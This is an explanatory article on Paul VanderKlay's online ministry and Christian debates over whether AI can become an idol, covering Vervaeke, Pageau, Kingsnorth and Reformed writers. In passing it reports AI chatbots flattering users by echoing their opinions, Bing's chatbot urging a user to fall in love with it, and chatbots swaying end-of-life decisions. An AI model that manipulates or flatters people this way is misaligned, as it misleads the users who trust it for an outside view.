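# Paul VanderKlay on AI, Idolatry and the Church's Response to Technology

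## Who Paul VanderKlay is and how he came to comment on technology

Paul VanderKlay is a minister in the Christian Reformed Church (CRC), a North American denomination of Dutch Reformed origin. He pastors Living Stones, a small congregation in Sacramento, California. Since late 2017 he has published long, informal YouTube commentaries about religion and the public figures who talk about it. The commentaries are also available as an audio podcast. His surname is spelled both VanderKlay and Vander Klay.

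AI is one of many topics in this work, and VanderKlay seems to have come to it indirectly. He came to YouTube because it puzzled him that people who would not enter a church were paying to hear a psychologist lecture on the Bible. Through this interest he found others who were asking why modern life felt empty to so many people, and some of them had strong views about machines. Reformed theology, the Protestant tradition that descends from John Calvin and others, stresses God's rule over all of life, so a minister trained in it needs little justification for commenting on psychology, politics or technology.

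### The Peterson videos

The psychologist was Jordan Peterson, a professor in Toronto who had become famous in 2016 for opposing a Canadian bill on gender identity. He then gave 15 lectures on the psychological significance of the Bible. VanderKlay watched them online and nearly fell out of his chair, he told the Christian magazine WORLD for its article *Jordan Peterson’s spiritual appeal*. Friends of his had churches in Toronto with empty seats, while Peterson was filling an auditorium at $30 a ticket. He also noticed atheists and agnostics writing in chatrooms that Peterson had made them curious about Christianity. No Christian he knew of was going through Peterson's ideas point by point, so he began to do it himself.

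According to *CRC Pastor Meets Psychologist Jordan Peterson in Video Conversation*, an April 2018 article in the CRC's magazine, The Banner, VanderKlay started his commentaries in November 2017. His biography on the Plato's Cave podcast page *Paul VanderKlay* gives December. In January 2018 he proposed a group for Peterson enthusiasts in Sacramento through Meetup, a website for organising local gatherings. By April the group had met three times, and Christians, atheists and people of other faiths had attended. On 3 April VanderKlay spoke with Peterson after one of VanderKlay's subscribers gave him a 30-minute video call that the subscriber had received as a perk for supporting Peterson. They talked about Peterson's appeal, C.S. Lewis and the resurrection of Jesus.

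VanderKlay told The Banner what was bothering him: "How could God be using a guy whose connection with Christianity is ambiguous". He thought a revival might be starting among people whom churches had failed to reach, and he wanted a part in it. He said many Christians go into "refutation mode" when Peterson calls the sovereignty of the individual the supreme moral value. He preferred to find out what Peterson meant, which he thought was close to, though not always a perfect match for, the Christian teaching that human beings bear the image of God. VanderKlay will spend a long time explaining an idea sympathetically without having adopted it, so readers can't assume he holds the ideas he explains.

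His audience was small for YouTube but much larger than his congregation. WORLD counted almost 7,900 subscribers, with some videos drawing tens of thousands of views, at a time when about 50 mostly elderly people came to Living Stones on a Sunday. The monthly meetings drew only about a dozen. "I couldn't as a pastor have designed anything this good," he said. Both magazines are Christian publications with an obvious liking for stories in which sceptics rediscover the Bible, and neither gives much indication of how many did. New people visited his church after seeing the videos, but WORLD gives no number. There is good evidence that he had found an audience that did not otherwise talk to pastors, but the revival was still only a hope.

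The podcast Deep Talks soon introduced him as "the pastor of the Intellectual Dark Web", a name then used for a loose group of commentators, including Peterson, who presented themselves as dissenters from mainstream opinion. It also placed his videos within "our present-day meaning-crisis", an idea that shaped his later commentary more than his association with Peterson did.

### The meaning crisis and This Little Corner

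The term "meaning crisis" comes from John Vervaeke, a psychologist and cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto. He uses it for a widespread loss of the practices and beliefs that connect people to themselves, each other and the world. He set out the idea in *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, a YouTube series of fifty lectures, each about an hour long. A discussion guide on a rationalist web forum, *[Lecture Club] Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, follows the series from Aristotle's view of the world to the theologian Paul Tillich.

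Meaning, in this usage, is closer to a fit between a person and a world in which that person belongs and matters than to a message hidden in the universe. That fit can fail, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Vervaeke*, Vervaeke speaks of the "little deaths" that come whenever the universe overwhelms someone's projects and plans. On his account, religions once helped people live with this through rituals, disciplines and a community that corrected their self-deception. Many people have since stopped believing the doctrines and lost the practices too.

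A pastor had good reason to take up Vervaeke's diagnosis, since churches are supposed to provide nearly everything on his list of losses, and the people writing to VanderKlay after the Peterson videos were describing the same losses in their own lives. But the diagnosis doesn't settle the cure, and Vervaeke is not a Christian. He has committed himself to "Zen neoplatonism", which joins Zen Buddhism to the late ancient philosophy that grew out of Plato. He hopes it can connect the religions as the Silk Road once connected trading cities, without anyone having to give up their own tradition. For a Reformed minister, the problem is deeper than missing practices, because the practices exist for the sake of God. Years later, VanderKlay was still considering whether faith could answer the crisis, or only some substitute for faith. The notes to his March 2025 episode, *Pursuing meaningful practice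 that aspires up among and gets in early*, link to a debate on that question between Vervaeke and the Christian writer Elizabeth Oldfield.

The two men have discussed their difference in public, including in a conversation before a conference audience that is transcribed on the website Petersonsphere. When Vervaeke spoke of "legacy religions", VanderKlay said he was unsure about the term, because nobody can say where traditions that large begin and end. He brought up Augustine, the church father, who had been a Manichaean, a follower of a rival religion of light and darkness, and later drew heavily on the Neoplatonists. He told Vervaeke that there was a great deal of Christianity in his formation too. He also described Vervaeke's project in pastoral terms, as love for lost people, and Vervaeke accepted the description.

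They were speaking as members of This Little Corner, the name VanderKlay and others use for a loose online community of people who discuss religion and meaning. Its main figures include Vervaeke and Jonathan Pageau, an Orthodox Christian icon carver who teaches people to read the Bible, stories and the world through symbols. VanderKlay explained Pageau's appeal with an analogy to Mono Lake, on the far side of the Sierra Nevada. When Los Angeles took the water that fed the lake, the level dropped and exposed strange rock towers that had been under the surface. He said that older ways of seeing are reappearing in the same way as modernity recedes.

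The Corner has no membership list and no creed. In the same conversation, Vervaeke called it "very amorphous", with a membrane that lets people in and out. VanderKlay said that a newcomer at lunch had enjoyed the morning without being sure what was going on. When VanderKlay asked whether the Corner had become a spiritual home for him, Vervaeke said it had, more than the university ever had.

VanderKlay's great-great-grandfather joined the Reformed Church in America in Spring Lake, Michigan, his great-grandfather moved to the CRC in Grand Rapids, and his grandfather and father were both ministers. VanderKlay said the CRC is home in one way and the Corner in another. He accordingly talks to two audiences, one that shares his confession and one that includes Orthodox Christians, atheists and people who are undecided. The Estuary network of local conversation groups, which he promotes, grew out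 of the second audience.

### The scale and form of the work

Podbean, which hosts Vander Klay's podcast, lists the running totals of episodes and downloads on each episode's page. The page for *Revillaging with Ancient Alien Technology to Save the World* (2025) showed 2,629 episodes and 2.1 million downloads. The page for *People Do Best When They Know What They Are For* (2025), dated 23 December, showed 2,649 episodes and 2.2 million downloads. He has a modest and steady following of roughly 800 downloads an episode, not counting YouTube viewers.

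VanderKlay has kept up this pace. *Paul VanderKlay's Podcast*, a directory page on Play Podcasts, showed 147 episodes in 2026 by mid-May, slightly more than one a day, with a median length of 55 minutes. The twenty it listed for May range from ten minutes to more than three hours. Four of their titles name Lesslie Newbigin, the British missionary bishop who wrote about the West as a mission field, and another concerns the upcoming synod, the CRC's annual governing assembly. None of the twenty titles mentions AI. As of October 2026 he still described himself on the podcast as a minister in the CRC, and his show notes from a year earlier ask listeners to support his work by giving to Living Stones.

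Those notes, for the week of 28 September to 4 October 2025, give a fair idea of how he works. He released ten episodes that week. One dealt with Exodus 16 and John 6, and in another he talked with identical twins who had fallen out over Donald Trump. Most of the rest start from other people's material. For the episode of 2 October, he linked eight videos by others, three web articles and a book about Mussolini and the pope. A recorded discussion of education between Jordan Hall and Annie Crawford appears in the notes to five of the ten episodes.

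VanderKlay thinks aloud rather than writing and revising chapters as a systematic theologian does. He is usually replying to something he has just watched, and he may approach the same clip differently the next morning. His remarks are therefore good evidence of what he was considering that day, but weaker evidence of a position he would defend, unless he repeats them over months or puts them in writing. They should carry less weight than a sermon or an article.

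Transcripts have their own problems. The one on Petersonsphere has no speaker labels, so readers have to work out who is talking from what is said. VanderKlay is the man with the Dutch Reformed great-grandfather, and Vervaeke is the one placing his bets on Zen. Vervaeke's name is spelled "Vervecky", and VanderKlay appears to say that he played "YouTube, I still haven't found what I'm looking for", where he obviously meant the band U2. These mistakes are harmless because anyone can spot them, but readers would miss a dropped "not".

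### When he began to speak about AI

The date of VanderKlay's first remarks on AI is uncertain, but the conference conversation with Vervaeke is a plausible early date. The transcript is undated, but VanderKlay refers in it to "the last four or five years" of the Corner, which would put it at about 2022 or 2023. Vervaeke raised the subject, telling the audience that AI would be unlike anything humanity had faced and asking Christianity and the other religions to turn to the problem. VanderKlay replied as a pastor, discussing how Christians talk when global threats frighten them, and deliberately named no threat.

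Others in the Corner were soon discussing the subject at length. In May 2024 Pageau published *Becoming Gods Without God*, a conversation with the writer Paul Kingsnorth that dealt with technology and AI. VanderKlay linked to a different Kingsnorth conversation in his 29 September 2025 notes for an episode called "God bless New Christian Leaders on YouTube". The link shows that he was paying attention to Kingsnorth, but not what he thought of Kingsnorth's views on AI or whether he discussed them at all. The description of the podcast episode *John Vervaeke - AI Sages & AI Demons* doesn't show VanderKlay's views on AI either, since it lists him among the people mentioned but not as a speaker.

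A title can also wrongly suggest that the subject is machines. The "ancient alien technology" in *Revillaging with Ancient Alien Technology to Save the World*, from 7 May 2025, is very likely the church. The notes contain nothing about AI, and they link to a talk from a 2022 festival in Germany entitled "Church as Alien Technology in Contemporary Europe".

The firmest date for his comments on AI is 10 October 2026, when he released "Can Rules Save the World?". An automatic transcript on Pod Engine, another podcast directory, includes a passage on why rules always need further rules to say when they apply, with robots and AI as an example ("you can't code the world"). He very probably made earlier remarks. Pod Engine lists 697 episodes of *Paul VanderKlay's Podcast*, but only from December 2023 onward, so a search there misses his first six years, including the months after ChatGPT appeared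 in late 2022.

Even in the October passage, the example of AI may not be VanderKlay's own. The speaker, presumably VanderKlay, says "Then he talks about" a sentence or two before mentioning AI, so he was explaining somebody else's argument and may have taken the example from it.

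## The argument that AI can become an idol

VanderKlay's fullest known statement about AI, made in the conference conversation with Vervaeke, does not mention idols. He admitted that he didn't understand what was coming and explained why Christians could hope anyway. He may well have called AI an idol elsewhere, since he also preaches and writes, and Pod Engine has transcripts for fewer than two thirds of the episodes it lists. This section therefore draws the argument mostly from the tradition that trained him and from other Christian writers who have applied it to chatbots.

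### VanderKlay on AI, trust and human limits

The conversation very probably took place in Chino, California, at a conference called The Quest for a Spiritual Home. Pageau (2023), in *The Quest for a Spiritual Home Conference Warmup*, says the conference ran from 18 to 21 May 2023, with himself, Vervaeke and VanderKlay as the speakers. VanderKlay repeats the conference's title almost word for word in his opening question to Vervaeke. Sherven, in an article for the Catholic archdiocese of Regina, also says that VanderKlay spoke there.

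In the transcript of *This Little Corner's Major Impact on the Future*, Vervaeke warns that people will lose their humanity unless they organise to meet AI together. VanderKlay responds by mentioning Christians who say God won't let such things happen, and he objects that God did let the Second World War and the killing fields happen. When Vervaeke appeals to Christianity and the other religions for help, VanderKlay points out that Christians can't even agree on how to take communion together. His hope comes from a pattern he sees in Christian history, in which the faith repeatedly dies and rises again.

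VanderKlay then turns to AI itself, starting with a comparison to the ozone layer. When people hear of a threat, they look for a countermeasure, and removing harmful refrigerants did reduce the ozone problem. He is less sure about AI. "I certainly don't know really what we're facing," he says, adding that probably only a handful of people do and that many of them disagree. So he returns to hope, but warns that worldly dominance tends to bring out nearly the worst in Christianity. He thinks Christians have enormous resources for a time like this, though rarely the ones they count as their strengths.

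These remarks are about human limits, the Christian claim that people are finite and depend on God and one another. On VanderKlay's account, people can't foresee what AI will do, and belief in God doesn't protect them from it. A preacher could easily go on to warn of idolatry, because a machine that seems to offer foresight and power would be an obvious thing to trust in God's place. VanderKlay did not do so in this conversation. The only false god mentioned is Moloch, when Vervaeke speaks of "the Moloch part of the AI". Moloch is the biblical god to whom worshippers sacrificed children, and people who write about technology use his name for competition that drives everyone towards a result nobody wants. So even Vervaeke seems to have been thinking more of the race to build AI than of the machine.

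The October 2026 episode on rules doesn't fill the gap, because idolatry concerns what people do with machines. The episode's line about being unable to code the world is about what rules can do, and so about the limits of machines. Vervaeke had made much the same point to VanderKlay on stage when he said that any algorithm or rule will admit some things it should exclude.

Christianity Today's *The Silicon Calf* (2025) supplies the missing step. It compares the hopes some enthusiasts have for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, with the golden calf the Israelites made at Sinai while Moses was away on the mountain. The Israelites wanted something they could see and be sure of. According to the article, the most advanced AI "cannot grant us the certainty we crave". VanderKlay's refusal to predict would fit this argument, but no record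 was found of him making it.

### The Reformed account of idolatry

The Heidelberg Catechism, a teaching document from 1563, is one of three confessions that CRC ministers promise to uphold. As a CRC minister, VanderKlay has therefore committed himself to its account of idolatry, whether or not he quotes it. He is also interested in how the denomination teaches its doctrine, and his show notes for 7 May 2025 link to a Substack article on catechesis in the CRC.

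Question 94 concerns the first of the Ten Commandments, which forbids having other gods. In the answer, believers promise to avoid idolatry, sorcery, superstition and prayer to saints or other creatures. They also promise to trust God alone, look to him "humbly and patiently" for every good thing, and give up anything rather than go against his will. The answer to Question 95 defines idolatry as "having or inventing something in which one trusts in place of or alongside" the God who has revealed himself in Scripture.

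This definition is broader than most people expect, because a person can have an idol without bowing to it or believing it is divine. An idol need not be bad in itself, since people can misplace trust in a pension or a spouse. Because the definition includes the word "alongside," a person who believes in God and attends church every week can still have an idol.

John Calvin gave a reason why people keep making idols. In the *Institutes*, his main work of theology, he called human nature "a perpetual factory of idols" and wrote that the mind imagines an idol and the hand then makes it. He thought that people feel uneasy with a God they can't see, and stay so until they find some figment like themselves to take comfort in. Calvin was arguing against images of God in churches, so applying the passage to software stretches it. But "figment like themselves" describes a chatbot fairly well, since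 engineers build it from human writing and train it to be agreeable.

In *The Idol Factory of the Heart*, the American Reformed teacher R.C. Sproul extends the idea of idolatry from images to beliefs. Addressing Christians, he argues that people who strip God of the attributes they dislike have made an idol, even if they still call it God. A chatbot would make this easy, because a user who dislikes one account of divine judgement can keep asking for gentler versions without a pastor interrupting.

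Isaiah 44 mocks a carpenter who cuts down a tree, burns half of it to warm himself and roast his dinner, then carves the other half into a god and asks it to save him. He doesn't see that his god is made of the same wood he burned. An essay from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network with Reformed leanings, applies this passage to AI. The comparison fits well because Isaiah's mockery depends on the wood being ordinary, and most uses of AI are ordinary too. An office worker may use a model to fix a spreadsheet in the morning, and late at night ask the same model what her life is for. But Isaiah doesn't criticize the carpenter for cooking with the wood, so the passage can't show that everyday uses of AI are wrong. Modern Reformation's *There Is No Breath in Them* makes a similar point: people made idols out of wood and iron, and God let Israel use both for the temple.

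The psalmist in Psalm 115 says that the idols of the nations have mouths that cannot speak and eyes that cannot see, and warns in verse 8 that those who make them, and all who trust in them, will become like them. *Image and Artifact*, a Christian statement on AI, opens with this verse and the verse in Genesis where God breathes life into the first man. URC Learning's *We Become What We Worship* (2022), the summary of a sermon on the fall of the northern kingdom of Israel, draws the same lesson from 2 Kings 17.

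The psalmist doesn't explain how people come to resemble their idols, but two twentieth-century critics of technology, both quoted in the Gospel Coalition essay, offer something like a mechanism. Marshall McLuhan thought that people become fascinated by any extension of themselves in another material, and he cited the same psalm in support in *Understanding Media*. Ivan Illich, an Austrian priest, argued that every tool has a threshold past which people serve it instead of using it, and that they shrink into "mere consumers" as machines grow more powerful. On this view, people who hand their judgement to a machine for long enough will lose the habit of judging. A reader who doesn't believe in God could accept this prediction about behaviour, though neither critic tested it on chatbots.

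Modern Reformation's essay also describes AI coming to resemble its user. Its examples include people who made catastrophic end-of-life decisions under a chatbot's influence, and the writer concludes that in every case the AI was "determined to craft itself" into the image of its user. That wording attributes a will to the software. The more ordinary explanation is that companies train chatbots partly on people's approval, and people approve of agreement. This is just as worrying for the user, who believes he is consulting something outside himself but mostly hears his own opinions back.

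In his conversation with Vervaeke, VanderKlay drew on none of these texts. The Christian writers he mentioned were Augustine, Chesterton and C.S. Lewis.

### An illustration

In an invented example, a man whose father is dying asks a chatbot about the side effects of morphine and whether his father's insurance will pay for a hospice nurse. He wants information, and he checks the answers with the doctor. The catechism gives no reason to call this idolatry. Its answer on the request for daily bread in the Lord's Prayer includes a plea to stop trusting in creatures, but Reformed churches have never taken that as a reason not to buy bread from a baker.

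A week later he asks whether he may break a promise never to put his father in a nursing home. It would still be fine for him to treat the reply like a talk with a sensible neighbour, as something to think about before he prays and phones his sister. He goes wrong if he considers the matter settled just because the reply came from the chatbot. The end of Answer 94 provides a test, which is whether he would follow the chatbot's advice to break the promise even if he were convinced that God wanted him to keep it. If he would, he trusts the chatbot in a way that the catechism reserves for God.

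People can be drawn toward treating AI as an idol. According to the notes to *Can AI Reignite Our Faith?*, a recorded discussion from Genealogies of Modernity, AI answers feel more authoritative when they come without sources or links, and people defer to them. Many chatbots now supply links, which should weaken the effect for anyone who clicks on them. One benefit, according to the same notes, is that people will ask a machine religious questions they wouldn't ask a person, and some go deeper in their search as a result.

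A grieving man might talk to a chatbot every night because it is always available and he has worn out his friends. The Heidelberg Catechism applies most directly to his case because its first question is about a person's only comfort "in life and in death", and the answer is that he belongs, body and soul, to Jesus Christ. Reformed Christians have never concluded that a grieving man must do without music or a dog, so talking to a chatbot isn't idolatry merely because it comforts him. Whether it is idolatry depends on what he thinks sustains him. The chatbot is only a distraction if he could bear to lose it but not God, and an idol if the reverse is true, even if he still goes to church. The speed of the replies also matters, because the believer promises in Answer 94 to wait patiently for good things. One complaint in the Genealogies of Modernity discussion is that a demand for efficiency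 is replacing the older habit of asking God and accepting mystery.

*Thinking about AI and Saints*, published by the Social Science Research Council, offers a more sympathetic way to understand this man. It points out that chatbots are intangible, and that religious traditions have the most developed ideas about lasting relationships with beings nobody can see. People who take their romantic and emotional troubles to a chatbot may be moving into territory that used to belong to religion. A Catholic might find the comparison with saints reassuring, but the Heidelberg Catechism lists prayer to saints with idolatry and sorcery, so for a minister like VanderKlay the comparison makes the late-night conversations look worse.

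Nobody could tell from the chat logs which of these men he is. Someone passing the time and someone who has stopped praying might type the same words, so figures on use reveal very little about idolatry. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) reports that 72 percent of teenagers have used an AI companion. That figure includes those who tried one out of curiosity, and it doesn't measure whom they trust. The catechism's test works best when people apply it to themselves.

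### Relying on a dependable tool

Most people who hear AI called an idol will reply that they also rely on their brakes, and nobody calls that worship. It's a good reply. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, which can only be disappointed, and most use of AI is plainly reliance. Christians have also made the accusation against so many things that it doesn't reveal much about AI. An essay for AI and Faith traces how Christians since the Enlightenment have found idols in progress, technology and government, until they learned to suspect whatever was new.

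AI's mistakes are a reason to use it carefully, but a poor reason to call it an idol. A chatbot can state a wrong date as confidently as a right one, so users can't tell from the wording when to stop relying on it. But an argument for idolatry based on these mistakes would weaken as accuracy improved, and a model that never erred would presumably be more tempting to idolize.

The biblical writers had a better answer, because they also warned against trusting in things that work. War chariots were about the most effective machines of their day, and Isaiah pronounced woe on those who trusted in them instead of God. In 2 Chronicles, the writer faults King Asa for seeking help from physicians instead of God when his feet were diseased, but doesn't suggest that the physicians were incompetent. In *AI-dolatry*, Douglas Wilson proposes that believers demote some idols and keep using them, which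 depends on the same distinction between whether a thing is useful and whether people trust in it instead of God.

So the objection refutes the claim that using AI is idolatrous, but not the narrower claim that a user can move from relying on AI to trusting it without noticing. That shift is easier with chatbots than with brakes because people confide in chatbots.

### Idols that answer

Isaiah and the psalmist ridicule idols for being useless. An idol can't hear the carpenter who made it, and someone has to carry it around. This criticism doesn't seem to apply to AI, which can often help people by answering questions, writing software and carrying out errands.

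The best-known reply is in paragraph 105 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025. The note quotes Psalm 115, whose idols cannot speak, and acknowledges that AI can, or at least gives the illusion of speaking. It says this may make AI more seductive than the old idols. It also calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity", since people design it, supply its training material and keep it running. The note argues that anyone who treats AI as a greater being to share life and responsibility with is putting a substitute in God's place. Such people end up worshipping humanity itself, it says, and become slaves to their own work. This is very close to Calvin's idea of a figment made in the worshipper's likeness.

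Other Christians are more impressed by what AI can do. A sermon illustration in Christianity Today lists features of generative AI that might attract worshippers: it feels no pain or hunger, it can't die, it offers daily guidance, and people may take its output for doctrine. It might even ask for devotion, as the Bing search engine's chatbot did when it tried to persuade a user to fall in love with it. One conversation is weak evidence for a new religion, but it shows that a chatbot can ask for devotion, unlike a wooden idol, which can't speak.

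Even in the Bible, however, people who consulted idols expected answers and sometimes believed they received them. King Ahaziah, injured in a fall, sent messengers to ask the god of Ekron whether he would recover, much as people now ask chatbots about their health. Zechariah complained that household gods spoke nonsense and that diviners gave empty comfort. AI differs in that its answers are often correct, which makes the prophets' mockery less convincing when applied to it.

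The catechism's definition of idolatry doesn't depend on the mockery. Christians believe the saints are living persons with minds, yet Answer 94 forbids praying to them because they are creatures. A Reformed Christian could therefore accept that AI speaks, acts and knows a great deal, or even that it might one day have a mind, and still have no reason to trust it as God.

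## Other views of what AI is

The catechism's definition of idolatry does not settle what AI is, but several people in or near VanderKlay's circle think the question matters a great deal. Vervaeke believes that machines might learn to be wise, the English writer Paul Kingsnorth suspects that a spiritual power is at work through them, and some Reformed writers see machines as human products that Christians may use. VanderKlay is known to have replied only to Vervaeke, and only in part.

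### Bringing machines up to be wise

Vervaeke laid out his view in a video essay in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. New Savanna's *An interesting video about the implications of current AI (GPT) [Vervaeke]* (2023), a blog post from that month, picks out some of its main points. Vervaeke told developers not to "code into them rules and values" but to ask what it would mean for the machines to flourish for themselves. He also said, surprisingly for a cognitive scientist who isn't a Christian, that a theological response was "ultimately what is needed". The blogger, half an hour into the video, wasn't sure what to make of that.

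Vervaeke went through the argument again in Climbing Mount Sophia, a conversation with Pageau and the Catholic philosopher D.C. Schindler on Ken Lowry's channel of the same name. Pageau (2024), in *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, credits the video essay with prompting it. Vervaeke starts by separating intelligence, which solves problems, from rationality, which he defines as how people deal with the self-deception that comes with being intelligent. He estimates that intelligence explains only about 30 percent of the differences in how rational people are. To correct yourself, you have to care whether you are wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't care, so he expected companies to build machines that were highly intelligent and highly irrational.

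Vervaeke thinks caring comes from being alive. An organism constantly makes and repairs itself, which biologists call autopoiesis, so some information matters to it and most doesn't. Everything a language model does is for its users. A machine that cared would therefore need something like life, as well as a culture of other machines to correct it. Vervaeke describes thresholds at which people will have to decide whether to go further, but he doesn't predict that anyone will build such a machine.

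If they do go further, Vervaeke thinks fixed rules will fail, because such a machine could remake itself as people do. He thinks the only way people know to form beings of that kind is the way they raise children. *Mentoring the Machines*, which he and the editor Shawn Coyne were bringing out in four parts, develops this idea. Mentors would teach the machines to care about what is true, good and beautiful rather than to serve human wishes, or in religious language, "align them to God". Vervaeke hopes that even a very powerful machine would then become humble as it discovered how small it is compared with reality. It might reach enlightenment and help people do the same, or fail and so reveal what is special about human beings. He thinks it less likely that it would become enlightened and leave, as the AI does in the film *Her*.

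The proposal puts most of the work on people. Developers could copy intelligence from the internet because it is common, but wisdom is rare, so somebody would have to supply better examples. The notes to Vervaeke's lecture *What AI Can Never Be* (May 2025) end with the same demand, that people who want wise machines first become wiser themselves.

The weakest step in Vervaeke's argument is from caring to caring about the good. A tapeworm makes and repairs itself, but it cares only about itself. As evidence that wisdom brings compassion, Vervaeke cites people such as Socrates, the Buddha and Jesus. But they were human, and later generations called them wise partly because they were compassionate. Nobody knows whether the connection would hold for a machine with a different kind of body and no childhood.

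VanderKlay could have responded to the video essay at the Chino conference about a month later, but on stage he did not say whether he thought anyone could mentor a machine.

### How the early claims have held up

Some of Vervaeke's examples are out of date. In Climbing Mount Sophia he denied that language models had general intelligence, because a model could score in the top tenth on a law exam and still fail to write a good eleventh-grade philosophy essay. The leading models at the end of 2026 write competent essays, work for hours on software, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades.

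Vervaeke had already conceded by May 2025 that language models show forms of generalized intelligence, according to the notes to his lecture. His case now depends on embodiment, caring and "participatory knowing". He distinguishes four kinds of knowing: knowing that something is so, knowing how to do it, knowing what a situation is like from where one stands, and participatory knowing. The last kind comes from belonging to a world and being changed by it, so a man who has read every book about fatherhood may still lack it.

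Self-correction is a harder case for Vervaeke. Newer models check their own work, notice mistakes and start again, because companies reward them in training for right answers. He expected real self-correction to require caring and something like life, yet these models show much of the behaviour without any obvious sign of either. He could reply that nothing is at stake for the machine, so it isn't really correcting itself. That may be true, but then his claim is about the machine's inner condition, and nothing the machine does could count against it. His complaint that models make things up still holds, though some do it much less than others.

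In an episode of *Voices with Vervaeke*, Vervaeke raised a similar worry about Christians who say that AI will never be genuinely intelligent as people are. If a machine one day does everything they can do, and does it better, they will have tied their faith to a claim that looks ridiculous. His guest Ryan Barton, a Christian who runs the Vervaeke Foundation, agreed and compared their position to the young-earth reading of Genesis he once held. Vervaeke's warning is sound, and it also applies to the lecture *What AI Can Never Be*.

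### Pageau's objections

Pageau accepts much of Vervaeke's diagnosis but doubts that the people building AI want a sage. In Climbing Mount Sophia he says that something like Mammon, the biblical name for wealth as a master, is driving the work, and that companies rush because they fear coming last. He mentions Elon Musk, who called OpenAI the most dangerous thing in the world and then built a rival, Grok. Pageau says nobody listens to warnings while so much money is at stake.

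Vervaeke replied that people inside the companies were listening to him, though he couldn't name them, and that he put the chance of success well below 70 percent but above zero. He also expected self-destructive machines to lose their owners so much money that the owners would pay for better judgement. This argument has some force, because customers pay for reliability. But a company can make a product more reliable without making it wise, and companies have mostly done that so far.

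Pageau also argues that whatever people make derives from them, so AI can only increase somebody's power or live as a parasite on human minds. He therefore dislikes comparing AI to children, since a child comes out of human nature and nobody designs it. Vervaeke answered that parents form children culturally too, and that his own students now surpass him. The recent mathematical proofs support Vervaeke in showing that something derivative can go beyond its source, since the models learned from human mathematics and still found what humans had not. The proofs don't bear on Pageau's deeper claim about where a thing's purpose comes from.

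Pageau's third worry is idolatry, which he ties to his first. He argues that people who put AI above themselves hand power to whoever owns it. His daughter's school in Quebec had sent pupils a government survey asking whether they would take their problems to an AI counsellor, on the grounds that it would lack human prejudice. He compares this to the image of the beast in Revelation, which speaks because someone else animates it. His account is more political than the catechism's, in which idolatry harms the worshipper's relation to God, but the two are easily compatible. VanderKlay, who has known Pageau for years, is not known to have replied to either the Mammon argument or the survey.

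### A channel for something older

Kingsnorth goes further than Pageau. He is a novelist and essayist who practised Wicca, a modern form of witchcraft, before he joined the Orthodox Church. In 2025 he published *Against the Machine*. In a passage quoted in the column *‘Against the Machine’ should be discussed everywhere* (2025), he writes that the West's upheavals have "historical, technological and ultimately spiritual roots". The show notes to Christianity Today's interview *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* put his view of AI more bluntly, comparing the internet to a giant Ouija board and calling AI an invocation, meaning that its builders may be summoning something without knowing it.

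Christians can't dismiss this view as easily as secular readers can. The apostle Paul told the Corinthians that an idol is nothing, but two chapters later he wrote that pagans who sacrifice to idols are sacrificing to demons. In his view, an idol is only an object, but demons can still exploit the worship it receives. A Christian who believes this has no obvious reason to think software is different.

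In Climbing Mount Sophia, Pageau compares training a language model to ancient divination, in which people threw objects, looked for patterns and interpreted them. A model produces outputs, human raters approve or reject them, and over many rounds the model settles into patterns that nobody deliberately chose. He suspects that very old patterns, such as uniting a group by finding a scapegoat, are present in human language and could return through AI. He says people who dislike the word "gods" can think instead of motives that have run through human societies for 100,000 years.

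The comparison is loose, because most of a model's learning comes from predicting human writing, long before anyone rates its answers. But researchers could test the secular version of the claim by giving a model stories about a failing team and counting how often it blames the newcomer. Finding the pattern would show that models absorb human habits, which almost everyone accepts, but it wouldn't show that a spirit is involved.

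The best-known evidence for Kingsnorth's belief, cited in the Christianity Today notes, is that the engineers admit they don't fully understand their own systems. That is true, and worrying for other reasons, but it doesn't settle the question. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. Whether a person accepts Kingsnorth's belief depends on what they already think about spirits, and on whether a given technology seems to them to bear bad fruit.

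VanderKlay has no known response to this claim. He has linked to a conversation with Kingsnorth, and Cary mentions him in *Where is all this tech leading us?*, a podcast episode about Kingsnorth's Machine. Neither shows what VanderKlay thinks of the claim.

### A made thing with lawful uses

Of these writers, Derek Schuurman is institutionally the closest to VanderKlay, as a computer scientist at Calvin University, which the CRC founded. Gordon College's *Can AI Chatbots Reflect the Image of God?* (2024) describes a talk in which he rejected both the fear that AI will destroy humanity and the hope that it will save humanity. He appealed to the "cultural mandate", the Reformed teaching that God's command in Genesis to fill and govern the earth includes developing what creation makes possible. He said that computers and neural networks were among those possibilities from the beginning and that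 God isn't surprised by them.

Schuurman knows the technology firsthand because he helped build a chatbot that answers in the style of C.S. Lewis. He lists benefits such as faster Bible translation, tutoring for struggling students, and software that sorts medical data so that doctors can spend more time with patients. He also worries about faked videos and about lonely people falling in love with dating bots. He points out that gold was used in both the calf and the temple, so the material itself doesn't make something an idol. He still thinks AI needs regulation.

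Schuurman says that AI is neither good nor evil in itself, but he also quotes the educator John Culkin as saying that people shape their tools and then the tools shape them. These claims are in some tension, because calling a tool neutral isn't very informative if it pushes nearly all its users in one direction. In Climbing Mount Sophia, Schindler fears less that machines will fail to match human values than that people will adapt themselves to machines until they pick up habits of heartlessness from a heartless kind of intelligence.

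Graham (2026), in *To Be a Christian Is to Sanctify the Machine*, argues against Kingsnorth. He reads *Against the Machine* as a philosophy of history, influenced by Oswald Spengler's theory that civilisations grow and decay like living things. On this reading, Kingsnorth believes the West has already died and can't be repaired, so the only real response is to unplug and wait for a new birth. Graham thinks this also answers critics who complain about errors in Kingsnorth's history, since Kingsnorth was never offering that sort of proof. This defence is generous, but a theory that factual errors can't damage won't persuade anyone who doubts it.

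Graham's own answer comes from 1 Timothy, which says that nothing is to be rejected if people receive it with thanksgiving, because God's word and prayer sanctify it. The passage is about food and things that God created. To extend it to AI, Graham needs something like Schuurman's premise that AI was always one of creation's possibilities, which Kingsnorth could deny while still accepting the verse.

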